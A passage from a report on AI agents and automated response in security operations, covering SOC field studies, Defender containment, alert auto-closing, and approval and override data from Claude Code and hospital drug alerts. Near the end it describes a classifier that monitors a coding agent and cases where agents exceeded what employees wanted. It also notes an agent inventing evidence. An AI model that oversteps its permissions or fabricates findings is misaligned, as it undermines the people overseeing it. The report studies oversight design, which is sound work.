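- They chose the tickets, and may have avoided unusual ones that the agent would handle badly.
- The agent was an unofficial research tool that they used at their own risk. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that official approval could change how much analysts trust it.

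Analysts were also becoming dependent on the agent. Near the end of the study, the heaviest user said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion". In 91 of the 108 tickets, the analyst sent no message after starting the investigation. A good draft with clear evidence may need no questions, so this isn't necessarily careless. But it means most of the review was silent reading, which the study couldn't observe.

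Time records don't measure how careful the reading was either. One analyst took a median of 7.6 minutes from loading a ticket to closing it, including the agent's running time, and estimated that a usual ticket took about 15 minutes by hand. The other two main users had medians of 9.9 and 20.6 minutes. Banstola and colleagues put the time saved at 30–50%, based on the analysts' estimates of their manual work, which nobody timed.

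In the earlier eight-ticket test, the researchers timed each ticket twice, once by hand and once with the agent, and alternated which came first. The agent reduced the total time by 36%. Most of that saving came from the four tickets investigated by hand first, where the researcher already knew the case when the agent ran. On the other four, the agent saved only 4%. Comparing only the first attempt at each ticket gives about 16 minutes by hand and 10 with the agent. A saving is therefore plausible, but this comparison has only four tickets for each method, and the researchers were testing their own tool.

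### Analysts with a chatbot

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025), an older and larger study, gives a different picture of what analysts want from AI. It analysed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked for eSentire, which sells managed detection and response services. eSentire helped to fund the research, as did CSIRO, which ran the intrusion experiment discussed earlier.

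The analysts used GPT-4 as a chatbot that could not search the company's systems. About 31% of their questions were about commands, usually what one did, and 22% were requests for help with writing, such as improving an incident description. Only about 4% were requests for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts preferred evidence and explanations to recommendations, and wanted to make the decisions themselves.

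The setup may explain much of this result. The model couldn't see the surrounding logs, and company rules prohibited analysts from giving it confidential data, so asking it for a verdict would often have been pointless. Its explanations also often included warnings about suspicious behaviour and suggestions for what to do next, so an analyst who asked only what a command did could still be influenced by an answer that called the command suspicious.

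The university agent offered a verdict on every ticket, and analysts kept two thirds of the verdicts. So analysts who rarely ask a chatbot for a decision may still accept one from a better-informed agent. In both studies, analysts valued help with gathering and explaining evidence.

Use at eSentire was very uneven. The busiest analyst sent roughly 600 questions, while 34 of the 45 analysts were light users. Monthly users grew from 4 at the start to 25 in February 2024, which shows that the model was useful to a growing group. Some people gave up early, including one who stopped after two wrong answers in a row. Judging an AI tool by its regular users can therefore be misleading, because the people who found its mistakes intolerable may already have left.

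Singh and colleagues did not measure whether GPT-4's answers were correct or whether investigations became faster or better, so the study provides little evidence about human override. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* describes a planned follow-up that will use two years of data and analyze what the analysts themselves report. It could show whether people ask for more verdicts as they get used to the model.

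### An agent that never got its permissions

In the third study, an organisation stopped an agent even earlier. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes six months in the security team of a multinational company, where two PhD students built three LLM tools with the staff. The study had 18 participants and shares two authors and some funding with the university study.

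One tool was meant to find computers that had stopped reporting to the company's security platform. It would look up each computer's status, identify its owner and draft an email asking them to fix the problem. A person would then edit or approve the email. This design is close to recommendation mode for a low-risk action.

To do this, the tool needed to query internal systems by itself. The company's AI governance team had approved a proposal that covered only the server running the model, so the researchers asked for more access and proposed controls on who could use the tool and what it could reach. They received no further approval during the study, so analysts continued to supply the data by hand, which removed much of the benefit.

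The governance team was concerned about access to data, and nothing in the published account suggests that an accuracy figure would have resolved that concern. A SOC can have good test results for its agent even when nobody has agreed who can grant the next permission.

The company's other tools fared better. One drafted search queries. At first it filled them with generic or invented values because it couldn't read the alert. The researchers added a box for pasting in logs, and the SOC director told analysts to contribute examples from their own work. Analysts reported using the tool more after these changes, but Hahn and colleagues did not measure how often the queries were correct.

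The third tool investigated the causes of incidents. A new recruit reported using it at the start of investigations to find an approach, and thought it could help train other newcomers. This use is sensible but riskier than the arrangement at the university, where managers reserved the agent for experienced people, because someone who learns to investigate by reading an agent's account may not know what the account leaves out.

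### What live actions would still require

If the university wanted to put its agent in recommendation mode, so that an analyst's approval would block a domain or isolate a computer, the agent's fixed set of functions would be a good starting point. The researchers could add one function for one action and enforce approval outside the model. The study's results suggest that the SOC should make several other changes first.

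The approval screen should state the action's exact target, how long it lasts and how to undo it. "Block the tunnel", for example, could mean blocking one web address or every Cloudflare tunnel on campus, which would also cut off students with legitimate projects. The agent should also check whether someone has already dealt with the problem, as someone had in at least two of the tickets with rejected recommendations.

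The 12 tickets with missing details matter much more when approval has a real effect. The agent should not be able to propose isolating a device unless it has confirmed which device held the address at the time of the alert and who owned it. Otherwise, an analyst in a hurry might cut off the student who has the address now.

Analysts wrote their own instructions for the agent and used them on 55 of the 108 tickets. This helped adoption, and the agent's drafts needed fewer changes. But personal instructions can change which searches the agent runs and when it stops investigating, so the study effectively covers several versions of the agent. For live actions, analysts could still control the report's layout while the SOC kept the investigation steps and the rules for proposing an action the same for everyone. Any change to those steps or rules would require a new test.

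The agent produced at most 70 proposals in about three months, counting every type of action. Even if all 70 had been for the same action, collecting the 300 cases needed would take over a year at that rate. A shadow run on the whole queue would be quicker and would remove the bias from analysts choosing the tickets.

The SOC would then need to find out why analysts rejected so many proposals. Some fixes are easy, such as telling the agent that student tunnels are common. This could reduce needless recommendations, but it could also lead the agent to dismiss an attacker's tunnel. The SOC should therefore test the new instruction on staged malicious tunnels as well as old false alarms.

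The university could measure how often its analysts catch errors by planting drafts that contain an invented web address or a genuine screenshot about the wrong malware. Some drafts should wrongly call an attack benign, because the field study provides no evidence that analysts would notice. The test should include newer analysts, because students stay in the SOC for only one or two years and experienced analysts keep leaving.

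The SOC would need someone with the authority to approve proposals. Students do most of the triage, and the February paper notes that they have less access to internal systems than the second-tier analysts. The university would have to decide whether a student may isolate another person's computer. If only the two full-time analysts and two managers can approve it, urgent proposals may wait overnight, and the SOC would need to arrange cover before turning the function on.

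## Operating figures from systems that close alerts or contain attacks automatically

Commercial security products already take actions that the university's agent could only recommend. Some isolate computers and disable accounts without human approval, and others close alerts before an analyst sees them. Most use narrow detectors or statistical models rather than LLM agents, and nearly all the published figures come from the products' vendors.

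### How Microsoft Defender contains an attack

Microsoft Defender, a suite of security tools, includes a feature called automatic attack disruption. According to Microsoft, the feature combines signals from computers, accounts, email and applications into a single incident, identifies the accounts and devices that the attacker controls, and contains them without requiring human approval.

Infinigate's *Defender XDR Automatic Attack Disruption* (2024), a set of slides by a Microsoft researcher, lists seven kinds of attack that the feature covers, including human-operated ransomware, fraud through hijacked business email, and account takeovers by password guessing. Impossible-travel alerts are not on the list, which makes sense because Microsoft designed the feature to act on a whole incident rather than on a single suspicious sign.

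| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Contain device | Blocks communication with a suspicious device |
| Contain IP address (preview) | Blocks an address linked to a device that Defender does not manage |
| Isolate device (preview) | Cuts most of a compromised computer's network traffic for a limited time |
| Disable user | Suspends the account |
| Contain user | Blocks the account's activity on protected computers but leaves the account enabled |

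Some of these actions do much more harm than others when they are wrong. In TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender 365*, Microsoft's Tamir said that isolating machines over a false ransomware detection would significantly disrupt operations, so Microsoft excluded key systems from containment. It has since extended containment to critical systems, using narrower blocks meant to let normal work continue.

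### Approval settings that don't cover containment

Defender also investigates alerts automatically and can act on malicious files. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes five levels, and customers can choose one for each device group.

| Level | When Defender acts on a file |
|---|---|
| Full | Without approval |
| Semi, core folders | With approval in operating-system folders, otherwise without |
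| Semi, non-temp folders | Without approval in temporary folders, otherwise with |
| Semi, all folders | Only with approval |
| No automated response | Never, and it does not investigate either |

Organisations that joined Microsoft Defender for Endpoint on or after 16 August 2020 start at full automation unless they change the setting. Cohen (2021) announced the same default for existing customers who had opted into previews. Many organisations therefore began remediating files automatically because of a default setting, without passing a deployment gate of their own.

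Microsoft supports this default with a finding that customers on full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than customers on lower levels. Customers on different settings may also have differed in size or in how often attackers targeted them. At the lower levels, a proposed removal that nobody answers within seven days expires as if rejected, so part of the gap may be malware that nobody approved for removal in time. The figure does not measure how many harmless files Defender removed.

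The word "semi" can also mislead, because Microsoft tells customers that attack disruption can still act without manual approval at the semi levels. A team that requires approval for all folders might wrongly assume that a person approves everything Defender does. By the definition used here, that team's devices are in recommendation mode for files but auto-remediation mode for containment.

A customer can exempt a group of devices only by choosing "no automated response", which also switches off automated investigation. None of the five levels lets Defender investigate a computer and then request approval before containing it. According to Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*, an administrator can also exclude individual accounts and IP addresses. A customer must open a support case to opt out of the whole feature, and still receives the alerts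 after opting out.

Microsoft advises against exclusions because they weaken protection. If an attacker takes over an excluded account, the system will not contain it automatically. An exclusion may still be right for an account that runs a hospital's patient records, provided somebody can respond to its alerts at night.

### Undoing a containment

An analyst can release a device or re-enable an account from Defender's action centre. Microsoft says to do this after dealing with the risk and finishing the investigation. Automatic device isolation also has a time limit, after which Defender reconnects the device.

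The time limit reduces the harm when the system isolates a computer by mistake and nobody notices. It could also bring a compromised computer back online before anyone has cleaned it, so the team needs to know how long the limit is and who is on duty when it runs out.

Some organisations run a script that regularly checks that every current employee's account is enabled. Microsoft warns that such a script could accidentally undo a containment by re-enabling an account shortly after Defender disabled it during an attack. Teams should test for this before relying on the feature.

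### 99% or 99.99%

For attack disruption, Microsoft defines confidence as a detector's precision, the share of its hits that are real attacks. It says it keeps precision at 99% or higher for containment actions, based on production data. To decide which hits were real, it combines machine-learning output, related evidence from its other products, and classification led by its own experts.

This is better than counting every hit that customers did not dispute. But Microsoft is evaluating its own product, and it does not say what share of the hits a person examined. Models that use the same signals as the detector may make the same mistakes. Before a broad release, Microsoft runs each detector in audit mode, which resembles a shadow run, and then deploys it gradually.

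Microsoft's *The agentic SOC*, a blog post about the future of security teams, claims a "99.99% confidence rating" but refers readers to Microsoft's explanation of how Defender establishes confidence, which gives 99%. The post says Defender contains tens of thousands of attacks a month. At 20,000 a month, 99% precision would mean about 200 wrong containments, compared with two at 99.99%. The higher figure may measure something else, but without a definition it is safer to plan on 99%.

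Secondhand reports can make these figures less reliable. Cyber Security News repeats the 99.99% figure and adds that the likelihood of a successful encryption attack fell by 300%, but a likelihood cannot fall by more than 100%.

Precision also leaves out the attacks that Defender did not disrupt. A detector can reach 99% precision by acting only on the most obvious attacks. This is sensible for automatic containment, but the customer still needs analysts for the other attacks.

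### What the speed is worth

Microsoft says Defender disrupts attacks such as ransomware in an average of three minutes. This average can include only attacks that Defender disrupted, so attacks it never detected do not raise it.

Microsoft described an attack on a computer at QNET, a direct-selling company, when it announced automatic device isolation. A user had opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows tool to download more code.

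- 09:23:20: two detectors raise alerts as the downloaded code runs
- 09:25:02: Defender decides to isolate the computer
- 09:25:28: the isolation is complete

The response took 128 seconds, including 102 to reach the decision. If an analyst had been watching and approved the action within a minute, the attacker would have had about three minutes instead of two. The case therefore supports automatic isolation mainly for hours when nobody is on duty.

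Microsoft suggests that waiting for a person could have let the attacker steal credentials and gain lasting access. That is plausible, but nobody can check it from one successful case that Microsoft chose to publish.

Speed justifies accepting some errors. According to the threshold formula given earlier, automatic containment at 99% precision is worthwhile as long as a wrong containment does less than 99 times the harm of waiting for approval. Most laptops easily meet that condition, but a server that controls a production line may not.

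### Closing alerts automatically

Closing an alert disrupts nobody's work, so a mistake is much less visible. The most detailed operating figures come from *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025), which describes a system in use at Sophos, where two of the three authors work.

AACT is a conventional machine-learning model. It estimates the probability that an analyst would add an alert to an investigation, based mainly on how analysts handled similar alerts over the past day, week and month. Alerts count as similar if they report the same kind of behaviour, or if they come from the same customer and share a user, device or other entity. If the probability is below a threshold, AACT closes the alert.

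If analysts have dismissed nearly every Cloudflare tunnel alert for a month, a new one would probably get a low score. But the score would rise if an analyst had investigated another alert about the same student's laptop that morning. This is an advantage over a rule that ignores all tunnel alerts, but only if the attacker has already triggered another alert.

Over six months, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Turcotte and colleagues report a false negative rate of 1.36%. To measure it, they sent a sample of the alerts that AACT would have closed to analysts, who handled them as usual. They also used the analysts' decisions to retrain the model, so that it did not train on its own output.

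This is a good method, and any team that lets software close alerts could copy it. The result still needs careful reading.

In the paper's tests on stored data, the false negative rate is the share of alerts deserving investigation that the system closed. If the live figure of 1.36% is defined the same way, AACT closed about one in 74 of the alerts that deserved investigation. The share of closed alerts that deserved investigation is a different measure. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, for example, the AIDA agent dismissed 7 attack alerts, which were 3.1% of the 225 attack alerts but 0.7% of the 1,017 alerts it dismissed, and a vendor could truthfully advertise either figure.

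Turcotte and colleagues sampled each type of alert in equal proportion so that rare types would be well represented. They don't explain how they calculated one overall rate from the sample, and the result depends on the method. Suppose a system closes 900,000 alerts of a common type, 0.1% of them wrongly, and 100,000 of a rare type, 5% of them wrongly. The true share of wrong closures is 0.59%, but a simple average of the two rates is 2.55%. If the common type had the higher error rate, the simple average would be too low.

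Misses were judged by analysts' opinion, since an alert counted as a miss only if an analyst thought it deserved an investigation. AACT normally displays a threat score and the main reasons for it. If analysts saw low scores on the sampled alerts, automation bias could have led them to dismiss some real attacks, which would have lowered the measured miss rate.

Turcotte and colleagues say the rate amounts to less than one wrongly closed alert a week for each customer, which still allows up to 26 per customer over the six months. They add that in all but two cases, the same attack also produced other alerts that AACT passed on correctly. This is reassuring because analysts need to see only one of the several alerts that an attack often triggers. However, the count of two includes only incidents that somebody found. Both were discovered afterwards, and Turcotte and colleagues trace both to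 alerts that analysts had mislabelled.

The 61% reduction is measured against the alerts that remained after Sophos had removed duplicates and applied filtering rules. On a public set of simulated attacks without that preparation, AACT removed 95% of the alerts but missed 9% of the malicious ones. The reduction was larger there because the queue was noisier and the threshold was different, not because the system worked better.

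*Carbon Filter* (2024), an earlier system, shows the same problem with relative gains. It filters alerts by examining the command that started a suspicious program, and it improved the ratio of real to false alerts sixfold on tens of millions of customer alerts. If a queue started with 1 real alert for every 99 false ones, a sixfold improvement would give 6 for every 99, and about 94% of the remaining alerts would still be false.

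### When an LLM closes the alert

A model that relies on past decisions has little basis for judging a new type of alert. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a team of LLM agents for triage, criticizes purely statistical systems for this and for needing large, well-maintained histories. An LLM agent can look for evidence about an alert even if nobody at the company has handled that type before.

An agent can dismiss an alert for a bad reason. In AIDA, the judging agent is instructed that a "false positive" verdict closes the alert, possibly with no further human review. It can give that verdict only if it has evidence that the activity was harmless, or if the alert's own contents show no sign of attack. Finding nothing in other logs is not enough by itself.

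This rule addresses the empty-search mistake described earlier, but it is only an instruction, so the agent can misapply it. A SOC could enforce part of it outside the model by closing an alert only if the agent cites a specific record and an automatic check confirms that the record exists. This would catch an invented web address, but not a real record unrelated to the alert.

### Agents in Microsoft's managed service

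Microsoft also uses LLM agents in Defender Experts, its managed detection service. In *Charting the Future of SOC*, Liu, Bharadwaja and Kumar (2025) describe how their team introduced the agents. The team first tested them on old cases, measuring precision, recall (the share of real attacks that an agent catches) and quality. It then ran them in "dark mode", where they investigated alongside human analysts. Next, it piloted them with selected customers before expanding their use, with people still reviewing the output.

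This is a useful example of a large vendor following roughly the sequence of historical tests, shadow run and limited pilot that kfriedemann recommends. However, Liu and colleagues don't publish any of the precision or recall figures, or say whether analysts in dark mode reached their verdicts before seeing the agent's. The team also improved the agents during this stage, so any results from it may look better than they would on new cases.

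By November 2025 the agents ran on 75% of the phishing and malware incidents in the service's analyst queue. For each one they produced a verdict, a justification, queries the customer could run to check it, and remediation steps. The 75% figure does not measure how often the agents were right.

*The agentic SOC* says that agents "automate" 75% of phishing and malware investigations, but Liu and colleagues describe people reviewing the work, so the arrangement is closer to recommendation mode. The 75% figure is not evidence for using agents unsupervised.

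Liu and colleagues also report that the service resolves incidents nearly 72% faster. An incident that used to take an hour could now take 17 minutes (if this means 72% less time) or 35 minutes (if it means 72% more speed). They do not describe the comparison, so some of the gain could come from easier incidents or other changes to the service. Even the larger saving would be evidence that agents help analysts work faster, but it would not show how often analysts have to correct the agents.

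### From human confirmation to autonomous action

Darktrace, another security vendor, sells a product with a switch between recommendation mode and auto-remediation mode. The product learns the normal behaviour of a company's users and devices and responds to unusual activity. Its responses range in severity from blocking a single connection to quarantining a device.

In "human confirmation mode", the product shows what it would do and waits for an operator to approve it, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The customer can then let it act alone everywhere, or only at certain times, on certain devices or in response to certain events. Darktrace says many organisations start with human confirmation and move to fully autonomous operation within weeks.

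Darktrace's *Keep the car running* describes the experience of one customer, the motoring organisation AAA Washington. In the first week, monitoring showed that a backup device was sending a gigabyte of data to a distant data centre every other night. The team then turned on human confirmation to judge whether the proposed actions were accurate and how severe they were.

That is a sensible order, but "within weeks" is a weak standard. A company that approved all 40 proposals it received in three weeks could conclude only that its operators would reject fewer than about 7% of similar proposals. If the operators approved them quickly without checking, even that figure would be weak evidence of the product's accuracy.

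Darktrace's *Stop the clock* argues for autonomous mode using an attack on a company that still had the product in human confirmation mode. The product recommended blocking a suspicious download, then recommended a stronger response as the attack continued. Darktrace says autonomous mode would have stopped the download immediately. The example fairly illustrates the harm that waiting can do, but a fair test would also count the harmless downloads the product would have blocked, since employees sometimes have good reasons to visit unfamiliar sites.

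AgileBlue, a smaller vendor, lets customers label each device for manual response, a task list only, isolation only or full response, and has a separate setting for cloud accounts. Customers can therefore choose which actions to automate for each type of target, instead of using one switch for the whole company.

### The wrong containments that nobody counts

None of these vendors publishes how often customers reverse an automatic action because it was wrong. An employee who wrongly loses access may call the help desk, and an administrator may restore the account within minutes. Unless someone reports the mistake or the vendor investigates, the action may stay in the vendor's records as a success.

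The most useful figure is the share of containments that turned out to be mistakes, which can be measured only if someone records the reason for each release. A count of reversals is not enough, because customers are also supposed to release devices after a real attack, once they have cleaned them, and a mistaken isolation can expire without anyone reversing it.

A SOC can do this for its own systems. Microsoft provides queries that find contained devices and disabled accounts. For each one, the analyst who restores access could record the reason as "false alarm", "attack cleaned up" or "released early for business reasons", and note how long the user was locked out. The team should also review containments that expired and any exclusion an administrator added soon after a containment, since both may point to an unreported mistake.

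One customer's records are rarely enough to test Microsoft's claim. If a company found 6 mistakes in 300 containments, its error rate would be 2%, but even if Microsoft's precision were exactly 99%, there would be about an 8% chance of finding at least that many. Microsoft has data from all its customers, so it could test the claim much more easily. Until it publishes a count of mistaken containments across those customers, buyers should ask for one, along with the rules for deciding which containments were wrong.

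### How far the evidence applies to LLM agents

*The agentic SOC* separates attack disruption from agents that reason about evidence. It describes attack disruption as fixed, policy-bound controls that stop known attack patterns. The detection behind those controls is more complex, because Microsoft also uses neural networks and small language models. But the system can take only a few kinds of action, and only when a tested detector has reached a high threshold.

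An LLM agent has more freedom in its searches and actions, which led to both the university agent's invented web address and its misplaced malware sample.

The detector's precision figures don't apply to triage agents. A detector can reach 99% because it is allowed to do nothing in doubtful cases, while a triage agent has to deal with every alert it receives, including the ambiguous ones. An agent that could pass doubtful cases to a person might be as precise as the detector on the rest, but its owner would have to measure that.

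A detector's mistakes are also easier to find and fix than an LLM agent's. If a rule wrongly treats one company's backup software as ransomware, it will probably do the same at other companies, and the vendor can correct it for all of them. An LLM agent's verdicts can vary, so one corrected case is weaker evidence that the problem is fixed.

Evidence about the actions carries over to LLM agents much better. A wrongly isolated laptop is equally useless to its owner whether a detector or an LLM agent isolated it, and the same release procedure restores it. Teams deciding what an LLM agent may do can draw directly on operating experience with time limits, exclusions and partial containment, and on Sophos's practice of sending people a sample of the alerts its software would have closed.

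A team could also combine the two kinds of system. The LLM agent would investigate and request containment, and separate software would carry it out only if a proven detector had flagged the same device or account. This would limit the damage from an invented finding or a planted instruction. It would also make the agent somewhat less useful, because an attack that only the agent noticed would still have to wait for an analyst.

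## Records of what people do with approval requests and repeated warnings

Security vendors publish little about how often customers approve or reject proposed actions. The best public logs come from software development, where AI agents also ask permission before they act. Hospitals have a much longer record of how doctors respond to automatic warnings about drugs.

### Approvals in a coding agent

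Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for approval by default before each of these actions, much like an agent in recommendation mode. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. If the figures are comparable, the rejection rate fell from 7% to 3%, which could mean that the requests improved or that users became less careful.

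Many users also stopped the requests from appearing. In its August post, Anthropic reports that:

- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking
- 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a command
- 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off

Some of the rules allowed any command. Many others allowed any Python or Node program, which is almost the same because such a program can run other commands. These users had in effect promoted the agent to a more autonomous stage themselves, without a gate. A SOC should therefore think carefully before putting an "always allow" button on its approval screen.

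### Trust or habit

jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy* summarises an earlier Anthropic study of how users' behaviour changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with at least 750 sessions. The interruption rate also rose, from 5% among users with about ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

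These changes are consistent with each other, because someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one before it runs, while someone who lets the agent work alone has to interrupt it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of the study's text, interprets the gradual shift as growing trust, but adds that some users may simply be changing a default setting to suit themselves.

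Trust could be justified, since most commands are routine and developers learn which tasks the agent handles well. The higher interruption rate suggests that experienced users are still paying attention. But it doesn't show whether they interrupt at the right moments, and a user may stop the agent because they have changed their mind. People who distrust the agent may give up long before their 750th session, which would raise the average trust of those who remain.

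Anthropic's August post gives more weight to habit, noting that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of requests to run individual commands. This gap is weaker evidence of habit than it looks, because a plan leaves more room for disagreement. A developer might reject a plan just to change one small detail, but has little reason to reject a command that lists files.

The results of a controlled test are harder to explain by trust. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and put one clearly dangerous command among each person's approval requests. The command was rejected by 143 testers (13.6%). The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

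The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous request at random. If it didn't, the people who had already answered 50 requests may have been those who always click fastest, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Even near the start, people missed five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the whole problem. That early catch rate is below the pessimistic 20% assumed in the earlier calculations.

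If every rejection in real use were a dangerous command that someone had caught, and users caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, as in the test, then the 3% rejection rate would mean that 22% of all requested commands were dangerous, which is hard to believe. Most rejections probably have other causes, such as a developer preferring a different approach, so they are weak evidence of how well users catch dangerous commands.

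Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish these results, because it was replacing manual approval with a feature that lets its agent work longer. Comparable figures from other developers are scarce. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* analyses how long coding agents work between human inputs, a measure of supervision that doesn't show what people approve.

### Drug warnings in hospitals

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software can check the order against the patient's allergies, other drugs and kidney function. If it finds a possible problem, it shows a warning, and the doctor can change the order or override the warning.

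*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of these overrides. Average override rates ranged from 46% to 96%. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors also judged whether the overrides were appropriate, usually by checking the stated reasons against medical guidelines.

| Subject of the warning | Warnings overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
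|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

(The last range should be wider, because one study listed in the review found that only 12% of overridden kidney warnings were appropriate.)

A high override rate can therefore be good or bad. Reviewers approved of nearly all overrides of drug-interaction warnings in one study and none in another. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a newer review still in preprint and not yet peer-reviewed, found a similar spread. The share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, and the pooled override rate for interaction warnings was 79.8%.

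*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers 4.4 million warnings at two Saudi hospitals. Inpatient orders triggered more than three warnings per drug on average. Staff overrode 95% of all warnings, often without giving a reason, but the researchers assessed only 307 warnings for appropriateness. A SOC could easily have a complete record of how analysts responded to warnings and still know little about whether those responses were right.

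Ignoring many of these warnings may also do little harm. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. Interaction warnings modestly changed what doctors prescribed but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent. The 95% range for the effect ran from a 44% reduction in the odds of harm to a 34% increase, so the warnings could still be useful.

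### How much of this is fatigue

Researchers often use override rates to measure alert fatigue, but Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 systematic reviews defined a measure of fatigue. They argue that alert fatigue would lead doctors to override all kinds of warning at similar rates. If the rates differ greatly, doctors may be judging some warnings to be less relevant, rightly or wrongly. In that case, clearer wording might help more than reducing the number of warnings.

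They recommend looking for a significant and sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. A SOC could do the same with planted proposals by measuring the catch rate when analysts start using the agent and repeating the test every few months. A catch rate that is low from the start and stays low would suggest a problem with training or the approval screen rather than fatigue.

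*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York to investigate what causes alert fatigue. Some of the alerts were reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccination that was due. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. An acceptance rate of 20%, for example, would fall to about 14% with one more reminder per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

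Clinicians with more patients or more visits did not accept fewer reminders. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders also did not decline over time, although a decline would be expected if people had slowly become numb to them. The number of reminders at one visit and their repetition seemed to matter more than total workload. The study compared clinicians with one another, so it can't prove that sending the same person fewer reminders would make them more attentive. The drug warnings in the same study were even less useful for detecting fatigue, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left the rate almost no room to fall.

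### Removing warnings of little value

A trial in nine Dutch intensive care units limited doctors' warnings to drug combinations considered high-risk in intensive care. According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, the change reduced the number of high-risk combinations given to patients by 12–14%. Patients also spent less time in intensive care, and staff appropriately monitored more of the high-risk combinations that patients received.

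This is among the best evidence that people respond better to fewer, more relevant warnings, because the researchers chose at random when each unit would switch. But four of the nine units had no interaction warnings before the trial, so some of the benefit there may have come from having warnings at all.

Some unnecessary warnings come from simple design faults, and *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes several from hospitals. One alert prompted doctors to verify a patient's medicines, but appeared when a doctor opened the form before the pharmacist had finished with it. Correcting a fault like this removes unnecessary alerts without requiring anyone to accept more risk.

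A SOC can look for similar faults by counting an agent's rejected proposals for each detection rule. If one rule causes half of them, fixing that rule is probably a better first step than training analysts to review faster.

### Why an override means the opposite in a SOC

Clicking through prompts without looking produces a high override rate in a hospital and a low one in a SOC, because a doctor overrides a warning to let their own order go ahead, while an analyst overrides an agent to stop its action.

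| | Doctor with a drug warning | Analyst with an agent's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the software | Objects to a person's decision | Proposes a decision to a person |
| Effect of an override | The drug order goes ahead | The proposed action does not |
| Result of clicking without looking | Override | Approval |

The Saudi hospitals' 95% override rate is comparable to Claude Code's 97% approval rate, not its 3% rejection rate, because in both cases people nearly always chose the option that let the work continue. In a SOC, the closest equivalent of a doctor's override is closing an alert, because the analyst also dismisses a warning.

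The hospital percentages should not be used to predict what analysts will do. A doctor has usually met the patient and chosen the drug before the warning appears, so the override reflects an independent judgement. An analyst may know nothing about a case except what the agent has written. Doctors also commonly give "will monitor" as their reason for overriding, and hospital staff can watch the patient afterwards, whereas an analyst who approves a lockout may never look at that account again. Attackers, unlike drugs, can also adapt to the alerts that a SOC ignores.

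The methods transfer much better. A SOC can have independent reviewers judge a sample of approvals and rejections, and report the results by type of action. It can also start by removing repeated requests about the same case, since repetition was one of the clearest problems in the clinical records.

### Grouping requests

Combining related approval requests is the simplest way to reduce their number without giving the agent more authority. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Best Practices for Reducing Unnecessary Medication Alerts* (2025) recommends suppressing warnings about interactions between drugs that a doctor orders together as a standard set. In a security operations center, an agent that finds 12 hijacked accounts in one attack could make one request covering all 12.

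If 600 requests were combined into 60 groups of ten, an analyst working an eight-hour shift would have eight minutes for each group instead of 48 seconds for each request. If 5% of the proposals were wrong and the mistakes were independent, about 40% of the groups would contain at least one mistake. Finding mistakes more often might keep the analyst more alert, but a single careless click could approve ten actions.

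A grouped request should therefore list every target and let the analyst remove individual items. Analysts in the university SOC often kept most of an agent's draft and deleted only the recommendation, which suggests that they would use this feature. The approval should cover only the listed accounts, and the agent should ask again if it finds another.

### Asking only about risky actions

Claude Code's newer "auto mode" asks users for approval far less often. The agent can read files, search, and edit files inside the current project without a check, because developers can review and undo those edits with version control. A separate classifier model checks most other actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. After a block, the agent usually tries a safer approach, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system returns to asking the user. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy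 Levels* describes a similar feature in OpenAI's Codex, which sends some approval requests to a reviewing agent.

In the test with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. People rejected only six of the commands it had allowed, so using both checks would have blocked 89.6%. A classifier that blocked everything would get a perfect score on a test with only dangerous commands, but in a separate evaluation, Anthropic's classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents.

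The classifier did less well on real mistakes. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. The collection includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it may lack the mistakes that are hardest to notice.

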